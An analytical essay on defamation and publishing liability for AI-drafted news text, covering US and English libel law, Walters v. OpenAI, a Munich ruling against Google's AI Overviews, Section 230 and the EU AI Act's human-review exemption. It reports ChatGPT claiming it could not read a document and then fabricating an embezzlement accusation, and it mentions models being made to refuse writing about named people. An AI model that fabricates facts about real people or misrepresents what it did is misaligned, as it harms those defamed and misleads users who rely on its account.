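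The U.S. Supreme Court applied a limit in *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton* (1989), a case about a newspaper in Hamilton, Ohio. A week before a local election, the *Journal News* quoted a woman who accused a candidate for judge, Daniel Connaughton, of offering her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida in return for help with an investigation. Connaughton and five other witnesses had denied her charges. The newspaper interviewed everyone present at the key conversation except the sister, the witness most likely to settle the matter. Connaughton also supplied tapes of an interview with both women. The editorial director did not play them before publication, and by the trial he had heard fifteen minutes of the two and a half hours.

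The Court repeated that failing to investigate is not enough, but distinguished it from "the purposeful avoidance of the truth." It upheld an award of $5,000 in compensation and $195,000 in punitive damages. But Connaughton's evidence was unusually good, because few claimants can show that a newspaper had the answer on tape and didn't listen to it.

### Can a model count as a wire service?

American newspapers have one well-established defense for printing an accusation they did not check. In July 1930 the *Tampa Morning Tribune* carried a dispatch from Washington about a congressman accused of possessing whiskey. According to the dispatch, John Layne, the congressman's secretary, had been indicted with him. Layne sued for $15,000, saying this was untrue.

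In *Layne v. Tribune Co* (1933), the Supreme Court of Florida accepted that a false report of an indictment is ordinarily libellous and that repeating a libel is ordinarily no excuse, but it made an exception for news agency copy. The judges reasoned that no newspaper could verify every agency item and still come out each morning, and that readers understood the local paper had not written these dispatches and was only a "screen" on which they appeared. The exception, now called the wire service defence, applies if the source is generally recognised and reliable, the report looks authentic, nothing on its face suggests that it needs checking first, and the newspaper was not careless or reckless. Many other states have since adopted some version of it.

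A publisher could make a decent argument for extending the defence to AI. Reporters with writing tools may produce more drafts than editors can verify. The Florida judges faced a similar problem and openly adapted old rules to what they called "modern conditions". If a newsroom has tested a model on one kind of work, such as summarising council minutes, and found it accurate over a long period, the editor may know more about its reliability than a Tampa editor in 1930 knew about a correspondent in Washington.

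The argument against applying the defence is stronger. The Florida court excused repeating what another organisation had already reported. When a model invents a fine, the newspaper is the first to report it. The newspaper also presented the roofing item as its own work, and the same judgment required a high degree of care for such articles. Bernard Rhodes, another lawyer whom The Daily Record interviewed, points out that the defence works only while the newspaper has no reason to doubt the source. Because people know that generative AI makes mistakes, he thinks it is unclear whether journalists could rely on the defence.

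A model's past accuracy may also be weak evidence that the disputed sentence is true. Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination suggests that models are least reliable on facts that appear rarely in their training data, so a tool that is accurate on council budgets could still produce a made-up record for a small contractor.

The hardest case would be one where a model shortens a genuine agency dispatch. A court could sensibly apply the defence to what the agency wrote and refuse it for anything the model added. The editor would then need to compare the two texts, even though the defence was supposed to spare her that work.

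### One false theft charge, approved in different ways

Suppose an AI draft about missing parking money states that prosecutors have charged a named county official with theft, when they have charged nobody. The editor may approve the draft without reading it, after skimming it, or after checking the court record.

In the United States the official's rank matters. *St. Amant* treated a deputy sheriff as a public official, applying a test of "substantial responsibility for or control over the conduct of governmental affairs". A county treasurer would meet that test, but a court would probably treat a cashier in the parking office as a private person. In England the same rules would apply to both. If the US state uses a negligence standard for private claimants, the likely results are as follows.

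| How the editor approved it | Cashier, United States | Treasurer, United States | Either official, England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | Probably wins, with compensation for actual injury | Probably loses, unless someone responsible suspected errors and avoided looking | Probably wins |
| After a skim | Probably wins, with compensation for actual injury | Probably loses, unless something gave the editor serious doubts | Probably wins |
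| After a careful check of a court record that was itself misleading | Probably loses | Loses | Could lose, if the newspaper proves the public interest defence |
| After a check that found no charge | Wins, and may get punitive damages | Wins, and may get punitive damages | Wins |

The last row should be rare, because an editor who finds no charge should delete the sentence. Such deletions are the main value of checking, but they don't appear in a table of lawsuits. The second-to-last row covers honest mistakes, such as a clerk entering the wrong person's name. Cases of shared names are less clear. The law firm Haynes Boone gives the example of a reporter who prints, without checking, an AI tool's claim that a college football player was arrested, when the person arrested was another player with the same name. If the reporter had found the arrest record but not compared dates of birth, a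 jury might still call him negligent.

The cashier's case is much the same whether the editor approved the copy unread or skimmed it. An editor who approves copy without reading it has not taken reasonable care, and if her newsroom has a policy like OPB's, which requires staff to verify AI-assisted material, the cashier's lawyer would show the jury that policy. An editor who skimmed the copy saw an accusation of crime against a named person, which is plainly dangerous to a reputation, and let it through. Bloomberg Government's contributors suggest that companies can use human review of sensitive topics, including crime, to demonstrate diligence. That works if the review took place, but a log showing that an editor approved 600 words in four seconds would help the plaintiff.

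The English column barely changes between the first two rows because the official doesn't have to prove carelessness. In England, an editor's reading matters only if it gave the newspaper grounds for a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest, and a skim gives it hardly any. The subject, missing public money, would meet the first part of the public interest defence, but the newspaper would lose on the second, which requires that belief.

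### Whether an editor is safer not reading

An editor who publishes the treasurer's column without reading it has no doubts about it, and without doubts there is usually no actual malice. The justices in *St. Amant* acknowledged the complaint that their test "puts a premium on ignorance" and encourages irresponsible publishers not to inquire. They accepted this drawback because they feared that a stricter rule would make the press censor itself.

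Checking can even create liability. American Journalism Review's *How Being Careful Can Hurt You In Court* describes psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson's libel suit against *The New Yorker* over quotations in a profile of him. The appeal court agreed that the magazine had no legal duty to check facts. But its checks had raised doubts about the quotations, so a jury could hold the magazine responsible for publishing without resolving those doubts.

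It is fair to judge an editor who discovers a problem and prints the article anyway more harshly than one who never knew. It is unfair to do the same to an editor who starts to check, feels uneasy about the theft charge, and runs out of time. She has taken more care than the colleague who approved the same draft unread, but she has given the treasurer better evidence against her.

Not reading a draft gives a publisher only a limited advantage, however. It doesn't help against the cashier or an English claimant, and an editor who hasn't opened the draft can't know which kind of person it accuses. A publisher also can't win just by swearing that it believed the story. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *St. Amant* that such assurances are unlikely to persuade where the defendant fabricated the story, or based it wholly on "an unverified anonymous telephone call". A court can also find recklessness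 where there were obvious reasons to doubt an informant.

As with the anonymous call, an editor checking AI output cannot ask who saw the charge sheet. Publishers also know that models fabricate. Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, notes that users have long been aware of the problem, and cites the reading list of largely non-existent books that major American newspapers printed in May 2025. OpenAI tells customers in its terms to check output for accuracy, so a publisher that has accepted those terms will struggle to claim it was not warned.

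The *Gertz* litigation gives this argument some support. Early in the case, the trial judge thought a jury might infer recklessness from the magazine's failure to investigate, together with earlier complaints about the writer's accuracy. He later ruled against Gertz on the point. But after the Supreme Court sent the case back, a second jury awarded Gertz both compensatory and punitive damages, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the verdict in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1982). Under the Supreme Court's rule, punitive damages required proof of knowing falsehood or reckless disregard for the truth, so the editor's reliance on his writer's good record did not protect the magazine from liability.

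Still, knowing that a tool sometimes fabricates is different from doubting a particular sentence. The *St. Amant* opinion refers to awareness of *probable* falsity. An editor who believes her tool gets 99 statements in 100 right doesn't think any given one is probably false. Human sources make mistakes too. If a court treated general knowledge of hallucination as serious doubt, publishing any unchecked AI sentence would be reckless, and publishers would have the duty to investigate that the Supreme Court refused to create. The Daily Record similarly expects actual malice to be hard to prove when a person relied on AI output, unless there were clear red flags.

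General knowledge probably counts as evidence but is not enough without something more specific. For example, the tool could have invented criminal charges in the same newsroom a month earlier, or the editor could have noticed that the reporter's source material never mentioned a prosecution. A manager who received reports of invented charges and told staff to keep approving drafts unread would look much like the *Journal News*, which left its tapes unplayed. A plaintiff would have a stronger case against that manager than against the editor with eleven items waiting, who may have known nothing about the earlier errors.

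Even so, AI drafting leaves the treasurer worse off in one respect. If a staff reporter had invented the theft charge, the reporter would have known it was false, and the newspaper would ordinarily be liable for its employee's knowing lie. A freelance writer's knowledge doesn't automatically count against the magazine that publishes the work. In an earlier round of *Gertz*, the Seventh Circuit (1973) assumed that the writer had lied deliberately or recklessly and still treated the publisher's responsibility as a separate question. But Gertz could at least identify a person who had allegedly acted that way. A model has no knowledge or doubts for a court to examine. Everyone in the newsroom may have believed the model's invention, and Browning asks whether the actual malice standard means anything when a machine produced the words.

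### Wrong advice that defames nobody

Libel law protects the people a text describes, not readers who act on a false statement in it, such as one about a plant. Courts have been reluctant to require publishers to check facts for readers' benefit.

A California couple needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* as a guide. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The judges held that the company had no duty to investigate whether the contents were accurate. In the New York Sun's *Why Publishers Don't Fact-Check Memoirs*, which discusses the ruling, an unnamed person in publishing says full fact-checking would push the price of a book above $100, and then nobody would buy it.

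The European Union's highest court reached a similar result for newspapers, on narrower grounds. On 31 December 2016 an Austrian daily, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, printed a column by a member of a religious order who had expertise in herbal medicine. It recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader kept the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher, Krone-Verlag.

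She relied on the EU's product liability directive, which makes a producer pay for damage from a defective product without proof of fault. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *VI v KRONE* (2021) states that the directive's definition of a producer includes anyone who presents himself as one by putting his name on the product. A newspaper company does this. But the Court's official summary, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), explains that the defect has to be in the product, and the advice was a service that the newspaper only carried, not part of the physical newspaper. The publisher, printer and columnist were therefore not strictly liable under the directive.

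The judges left open fault-based claims under national law, so a reader in the same position could still argue that an editor should have noticed the error. A model shortening a remedy might confuse hours with minutes in a sentence that still reads smoothly, and an editor who knew nothing about horseradish would have little reason to question it. To win on fault, the reader would have to show that a reasonable editor would have looked it up.

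A publisher can strengthen a reader's case by saying that it has checked its content. The judges in *Winter* observed that a publisher may choose to take on the burden of checking, even though publishing itself doesn't impose it. If a health website prints "reviewed by our medical editor" above an AI-written remedy, it tells readers that someone checked. A reader who relied on that label has a better case than the couple in *Winter* who relied on the mushroom book. Whether a court would accept it depends on national law and on what the label promised. A site without such a label gives its readers less to rely on and may run less legal risk.

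## What liability stays with the AI developer

The roofing contractor can sue the newspaper and, in England, the editor too. The law is much less settled on whether he can also sue the company that built the model, but the editor's approval does not decide it. A court would ask whether the developer itself published the falsehood and, in the United States, whether it was at fault.

### Two defendants and one debt

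When several people cause the same harm, the law often makes each of them liable for all of it. Under this rule of joint liability, a claimant can collect the full sum from whichever defendant has the money, but only once. A defendant that has paid more than its share can then claim the excess (called "contribution") from the others. In England, judges set these shares under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, based on what is "just and equitable" given how far each party was responsible for the damage.

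Suppose a court awards the contractor £30,000 and considers the newspaper 70% responsible and the developer 30%. The contractor can take the whole £30,000 from the newspaper, which can then claim £9,000 from the developer. In American states that have limited joint liability, he might have to collect £21,000 from the newspaper and £9,000 from the developer, and bear the loss if either couldn't pay. Under both systems, the editor's approval may increase the newspaper's share, but it doesn't cancel the developer's.

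A developer that sells a writing tool to newsrooms may still be liable for a libel in the tool's output, even though printing it was the newspaper's separate decision. The first publisher of a libel is generally liable for repetition that it could reasonably have expected, and the developer can expect newsrooms to print what the tool produces. If the developer told customers to check the text first, that is a good argument for reducing its share of liability but a weaker one for eliminating it, because the warning suggests that the developer foresaw what an unchecked draft might do.

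Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a misidentified football player who sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI platform together. Lambert doesn't predict who would win. He notes that the leading American case left open what happens when someone repeats an AI system's output, as a newspaper does when it prints an AI-generated draft.

### Walters v. OpenAI

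That case began in May 2023 with Frederick Riehl, editor-in-chief of the gun news site AmmoLand.com. He was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT answered that it could not open links, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary anyway. This summary said the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, of embezzling the foundation's money.

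Riehl checked ChatGPT's accusation, as editors are expected to do under newsroom policies. Clements (2025) reports in *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation* that Riehl phoned the foundation's executive vice president, who told him the accusation was untrue. Within ninety minutes Riehl knew that ChatGPT had fabricated the accusation, and he did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI over the ChatGPT output that Riehl had received.

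In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

Her first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the output as stating "actual facts". ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it couldn't read the document and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. OpenAI also warned of errors in its terms. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before, and he did not believe this output.

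The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut an OpenAI expert who called the company's efforts against fabrication industry-leading. He argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would sometimes invent facts. Cason answered that this would make a developer liable "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence. She also found that Walters was a public figure on gun rights and had not shown that OpenAI knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded it.

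The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him. He could not claim punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, as Georgia law requires.

Both the warnings and the fault standard have drawn criticism. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, is largely unsympathetic to Walters but observes that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing such cases. It adds that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court judges it. Walters's brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, compared the company to "the neighborhood gossip" who admits that a story may not be true and tells it anyway.

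The result might have been different if Riehl had approved the summary unread and AmmoLand had published it. Walters would have had a better claim to damages, and Riehl's disbelief would no longer have helped OpenAI. OpenAI's warnings would also have mattered less, because AmmoLand's readers would not have seen them. When an editor approves AI text for publication, it appears under the newspaper's name without the developer's disclaimers. If a court judged the text by what those readers saw, OpenAI would lose much of its first ground. It would keep the second, which depended on how OpenAI had built and described ChatGPT, not on what Riehl did with the answer.

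Walters told Clements that he did not appeal because he lacked the resources for a long fight. The decision therefore remains the view of one trial judge, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

### The Munich court's answer

A year later, on 28 May 2026, a German court treated an AI model's output as its developer's own words. The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Two related Munich publishing companies found that Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for their business, and that the resulting summary began with "Yes". It accused them of dubious practices and subscription traps, and wrongly linked them to other companies. The main source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention them.

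In LG München I (2026), Google argued that it had only displayed information from other people's websites. The regional court rejected this because the AI overview had its own wording and structure, including a section of advice on what to do about the supposed scam. More importantly, the overview made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges attributed those claims to Google because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and it alone had influence over the algorithms.

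German courts ordinarily protect search engines from liability until someone notifies them of an obvious violation, because no search engine can vet the whole web. The Munich judges thought Google could check an overview, at least by comparing it with the pages it was based on. They also worried that victims would have nobody to sue if Google were not responsible, because the owners of the linked websites had not made the false claims.

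Google's lawyers said users could follow the links in the AI overview and knew better than to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with more research. German law already applies this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The judges found no hint in the overview that it might be unreliable. They added that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link behind it.

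This is nearly the reverse of Cason's reasoning about warnings, but the two courts were answering somewhat different questions. Riehl received specific warnings during his conversation with ChatGPT, while the Munich court found none in the overview. Walters also wanted damages, whereas the publishers wanted an order to stop. German law requires no fault for such an order, so the Munich court never had to decide whether Google had been careless. It ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and did not award damages.

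Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability highly unusual. The German ruling against Google is an interim injunction and is not final. Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

Applying the ruling to a newsroom would take a further step, because Google both developed the AI and presented its text to the public. When a newspaper licenses a writing tool, the newspaper presents the text to readers, while the developer controls the algorithm. The court relied on both of Google's roles and had no reason to say which mattered more. A German judge could easily hold the newspaper liable as the speaker and the developer liable for helping to cause the harm. The judge could also find that the newspaper made the words its own by approving them,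 and not consider the developer's liability.

Editorial approval also can't protect against errors that a developer's product introduces afterwards. UTS (2026) describes a *Sydney Morning Herald* story about a historical child murder. The story credited its illustrator by name, as is usual, but Google's AI summary identified the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the error, but the newspaper's checks could not have caught it because it appeared only in the summary.

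### What later American cases add

In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a libel suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Starbuck lists 22 false statements that Google's AI made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of rape and convicted of assault. The court declined to follow *Walters* at such an early stage (Adams, 2026). Google said that it warned users about errors, but the judge did not know the wording of the warnings or which users had seen them, and left the matter for later.

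Starbuck also alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements. Walters had shown only that OpenAI knew ChatGPT made mistakes in general. If Starbuck can prove that the people responsible at Google knew about these particular falsehoods and could have stopped them, he will have much better evidence of fault than Walters did. He has not yet proved any of his allegations. His figure of 2,843,917 users who received falsehoods about him came from Google's AI, and the judge accepted it only because she had to assume at this stage that his allegations were true.

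Another plaintiff, James Keene, says that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence and kept making false claims after he complained. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October.

Unlike Walters, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric has evidence of lost business. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had pulled out after reading in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over its sales practices. No government had ever sued it. The company sued Google in state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court.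 In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had done so too late, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains. The ruling concerned which court should hear the case, not whether Google was liable.

A company in the roofing contractor's position would find these precedents hard to use. Starbuck, Keene and Wolf River could see that the false statements came from Google. The contractor sees only a newspaper article, and may not know that a model wrote any of it, let alone whose model. He can notify the newspaper, but he can't put the developer on notice unless the newspaper tells him which tool it used, so the newspaper's approval may in practice protect the developer by hiding its involvement.

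### Whether Section 230 covers text that a model composes

American websites have broad immunity for what other people post on them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If a customer posts a libel about a contractor on a review site, the contractor can sue the customer but not the site.

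On a plain reading of Section 230, a developer whose model invents a fine is at least partly responsible for creating that information and so gets no immunity. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer take this view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case did not include Section 230 immunity.

A developer can argue in its defence that a model only rearranges material other people wrote, at a user's request. This argument is strongest when a model accurately summarises a libellous website, because the damaging claim came from someone else. It is weak for the invented fine, which appears in no source. The Munich judges made a similar distinction under German law when they stressed that none of the linked pages contained the claims.

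Section 230 immunity covers users as well as providers, so it might also protect an editor who signs off on AI-generated text. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a federal appeals court considered an editor who had received an email accusing a lawyer of owning looted art, made small changes and sent it to his mailing list. The court held that selecting and lightly editing someone else's text did not make him its creator, and that he could be immune if he reasonably believed the sender had meant it for publication. A newspaper that published an AI company's draft online might argue that it did no more than this. If that argument worked, the editor would not be liable for the text, while the developer would have no immunity.

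The argument should probably fail. The reporter asked for the article, supplied the press release and published the result as the newspaper's own work, so the newspaper helped develop the text in a way that the mailing-list editor did not. Under the statute, content can have more than one creator, so a court could refuse immunity to both companies. Section 230 would not protect the printed edition in any case.

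### What the contracts move

Developers have invoked human checking in court as well as in their terms. In an earlier brief in the *Walters* case, OpenAI argued that nearly everyone agrees a responsible user checks a model's answers before relying on them or passing them on. OpenAI's terms of service require customers to check output and tell them not to treat it as "a sole source of truth or factual information", as quoted in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). Anthropic's consumer terms have likewise told users to confirm output independently before relying on it, and Google's have advised discretion before publishing it.

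These clauses give the developer evidence that it warned its customers. In *Walters*, such evidence helped OpenAI on both defamatory meaning and fault. The clauses also make it harder for a newspaper to blame the developer for an error the newspaper had agreed to check for.

Other clauses limit how much the developer can owe. OpenAI's consumer terms have limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. A reporter paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI, however large the libel judgment. Contracts with larger customers usually set a higher cap, often a year's fees.

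An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all offered business customers indemnities against some claims that AI output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, subject to conditions. Those indemnities don't cover the newspaper for a libel claim over an invented fine, because libel is not an intellectual property claim. OpenAI's general terms have also required business users to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims about their use of the service.

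A clause like that comes closer to moving liability than editorial approval does. If the contractor won £30,000 and a court put 30% of it on the developer, the newspaper might have to reimburse the developer's £9,000. The English contribution statute allows such arrangements between parties to a contract. But the contract would move the cost whether the editor had read the draft carefully, skimmed it or never opened it. The contractor could still sue both companies, which matters if the newspaper goes bankrupt.

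Newspapers usually insure against libel through specialist media liability policies, because ordinary American business policies exclude libel claims against publishers. A media policy may well cover an AI-written article unless it excludes AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, and one version removes cover for the category of injury that includes libel. These exclusions matter most to businesses outside the media, such as a roofing firm that publishes an AI-written blog about its competitors. A newspaper would still need to check its media policy for similar wording, and for any condition that a person must review the text. Such a condition would make an approval log financially valuable, provided the log was honest.

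### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Courts and legislators still have to decide how much liability developers should bear. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a general principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), that the law should minimize the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to put liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, since that party will then pay for prevention wherever it costs less than the damages.

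With AI text, the answer depends on the kind of error. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that newspapers publish a million AI-drafted items in a year and 10,000 contain a harmful falsehood. Checking an item costs £5 and always finds any error. Half of the falsehoods are in the 50,000 items that accuse somebody of wrongdoing. The developer could spend £1 million to halve the error rate across all items.

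| Precaution | Cost | Falsehoods prevented | Cost of preventing each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer improves the model | £1,000,000 | 5,000 | £200 |
| Editors check every item | £5,000,000 | 10,000 | £500 |
| Editors check only accusations | £250,000 | 5,000 | £50 |

Editors can prevent false accusations at the lowest cost because they can pick out accusations from the other items. Checking the remaining 950,000 items, which are routine copy, would cost £950 for each falsehood found, while the developer could remove half of those falsehoods for £400 each. The gap would widen if editors missed some of the falsehoods in the items they checked. On these numbers, the law should encourage both to act, and a rule that made only one of them liable would weaken the other's reason to do so.

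AEI argues for leaving most of the liability with publishers. It expects someone libelled in a newspaper's AI-assisted article to have poor odds against the developer and better odds against the newspaper. AEI considers this good policy because it encourages journalists to verify the text and developers to warn users and reduce errors. An editor also knows things the developer doesn't, such as whether anyone will publish the text and what the press release said. Publishers that lose money because of errors can demand better tools or change supplier, so some of the pressure should still reach the developer.

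That pressure may be weak. A regional newspaper can't easily measure how often a model invents facts about small contractors, and it has little bargaining power with OpenAI or Google. The developer has the test results, and an improvement it makes once benefits every newsroom that uses the model. Kalai and colleagues found that standard tests reward guessing, which suggests that developers still have changes to make that no editor can make. A New York University law clinic urged the Georgia court to ask whether OpenAI could have used a different design that would have prevented the false output, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025).

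Cason feared that a developer facing liability for every mistake "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all". Calabresi's approach suggests that the developer would instead pay for the harm, raise its prices and keep operating as long as the product is worth more than it costs. The Munich court rejected a similar warning because Google had offered no evidence that liability would make AI search impossible. The more realistic danger is that a developer would make its models refuse to write about named people, which would block accurate reporting as well as fabrications. A design-based test reduces that danger by requiring only precautions that were available and worth their cost.

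Either the editor or the developer could easily have fixed the error in the roofing item. The press release was short, and anyone who compared it with the 200-word draft could have seen that the release didn't mention a fine. Software can make a rough version of the same comparison. A developer could build that check into the writing tool once, so that the sentence about the fine would reach the editor marked as having no source.

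## The European rule that lets human review replace an AI label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-generated. They are exempt if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Human review therefore has a legal effect on the day of publication, whereas libel courts look at an editor's checking only after someone has complained.

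The rule is meant to inform readers, not to give people like the roofing contractor a remedy. If the newspaper that printed the invented fine were in France or Germany, he would still have to seek compensation or a correction under that country's law, because Article 50(4) covers only whether the item should have carried a label.

The Act doesn't define human review. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission thinks authorities should read the term. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Publishers still have good reason to follow them, because the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 50.

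### Which texts need a label

The rule covers texts like the roofing item. The European Commission considers that matters of public interest can be purely local, and that they include public services, health, consumer safety and the administration of justice. Its examples include a newspaper website's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision, a lifestyle site's AI-altered comparison of diets for a particular disease, and a weather service's AI-generated storm warning. The rule does not cover fantasy novels, ordinary product descriptions, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it.

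The duty to label belongs to the deployer, which here is the newspaper company. Journalists who use an AI tool on their employer's instructions are not separate deployers, and the company remains the deployer even if a freelancer operates the tool. An editor's review can therefore release her employer from the duty, but if she approves the text without reviewing it, the employer, not the editor, has broken the rule.

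### What the Commission counts as review

The European Commission describes human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content". The reviewer must have relevant knowledge of the subject, use professional judgement and at least check the facts. The alternative is editorial control, in which a responsible editor or editorial body has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority in practice.

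Under the guidelines, correcting spelling and grammar is not enough to replace a label, and neither is having an editorial policy, using automated review, or giving "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". By that standard, the roofing item needed a label. The editor read it and shortened the headline, but she didn't check whether the contractor had ever paid a fine.

The Commission's examples of adequate review include internal peer review of an academic blog, compliance staff's review of their company's sustainability report, and a person's review of an AI-assisted translation. The Commission considers review inadequate when a second AI system edits a site's AI-generated articles and a human then checks only the grammar. A self-published AI-generated book on climate change also fails if no competent person has reviewed it.

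One of the approved examples is less demanding than the definition. It describes AI-generated public safety warnings that an official has "approved" before they go out, and doesn't mention fact-checking. An official who approved a flood warning without reading it would presumably fail the test, since cursory approval doesn't count. But a publisher looking for an easy way to comply could cite that example.

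Software that compares a draft with its source could flag the sentence about the fine, probably more reliably than an editor in a hurry. But automated review is excluded, so a newsroom that used the software without a human reviewer would have to label its articles. The exclusion is still defensible, because a second model may share the first one's weaknesses and can't be held responsible for its decision. The guidelines don't stop a newsroom from using software to flag doubtful sentences for an editor to investigate.

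The guidelines are less clear about how much checking the editorial control option requires. They make fact-checking an explicit minimum for human review, but under editorial control they mention it only as one ground on which an editor might reject a text. They also accept an AI-generated summary subject to the control of a newspaper's editor-in-chief, and no editor-in-chief personally checks every summary. A newspaper could therefore argue that it needs a working system of control, not a fact-check of each item. That standard would resemble the Italian *direttore responsabile*'s duty of control.

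The opposing argument is that a system that lets unchecked AI text through does not control the text's substance in practice. This seems the better reading, because the guidelines exclude cursory approval under both options. Otherwise, a publisher could avoid the fact-checking requirement by calling a quick skim "editorial control".

### When AI changes the text after approval

An editor's review covers only the version she reviewed. If an AI tool makes a substantive change after sign-off, the European Commission considers the labelling exemption void, and the publisher must label the new text or have someone review it.

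An article often changes after an editor approves it. A newspaper might use AI to shorten it for a phone app, translate it for a partner site or summarise it for a newsletter. Suppose a careful editor removes the invented fine from the roofing item, and a summarising tool then changes "the contractor, who has worked on six schools" to "the council's contractor for six schools". She never saw this new error, and her review of the article doesn't exempt the summary from the AI label.

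The same applies when a person wrote the original. A reporter's own article needs no label, but an AI-generated summary of it does unless someone reviews the summary. Automatic spelling correction after sign-off shouldn't cancel the exemption, since only substantive changes do. The guidelines don't specify when a stylistic change becomes substantive, and a rewritten headline could count as either. For example, changing "Council queries roofing bill" to "Council disputes roofing bill" replaces only one word, but the new headline reports a disagreement.

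### Who has to be named

For human review to replace the label, someone must also hold editorial responsibility, which the European Commission takes to mean ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The holder can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. The public should be able to find the holder's identity and contact details easily, for instance in a website's legal information or in a printed newspaper's list of its publisher and staff.

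The newspaper can name the company or a function such as "editor-in-chief" instead of the editor who reviewed the article, and it doesn't have to put the details beside the article. Many European newspapers already publish this information under their national press laws. The contractor would know where to send his complaint, but not who approved the sentence or whether anyone had checked it.

The European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 EU regulation on media independence, defines editorial responsibility differently from the AI Act. It describes it as "effective control" over the selection and organisation of what a media service publishes, "regardless of the existence of liability under national law". The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the AI Act in line with existing media law, but treats the AI Act's version of editorial responsibility as a distinct concept that also covers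 publishers outside the media.

The difference would have mattered for the *Sitzredakteur*, the German editor hired to serve prison sentences. He had no control over the newspaper, so he would not have met the Media Freedom Act's definition, though he might have passed the AI Act's test of legal responsibility. His newspaper would still have needed to show that somebody else had really reviewed or controlled the content, so the two conditions in Article 50(4) together give some protection against editors in name only.

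The guidelines give the example of a publishing company that holds editorial responsibility for its newspaper. In Sweden, however, an individual, the *ansvarig utgivare*, has both control and criminal liability, so a Swedish newspaper would be safest naming that person.

### What publishers must keep on paper

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out how publishers can show that they comply. Bontcheva and Bechmann chaired its two working groups. Commitment 4 covers human review and divides signatories into two groups.

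Newspapers, broadcasters and other media providers that are already subject to editorial standards and to regulation or self-regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories, such as a company with a health blog, must have a review policy. It must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and organisational measures that ensure adequate review before publication. These signatories don't have to document the review of individual texts.

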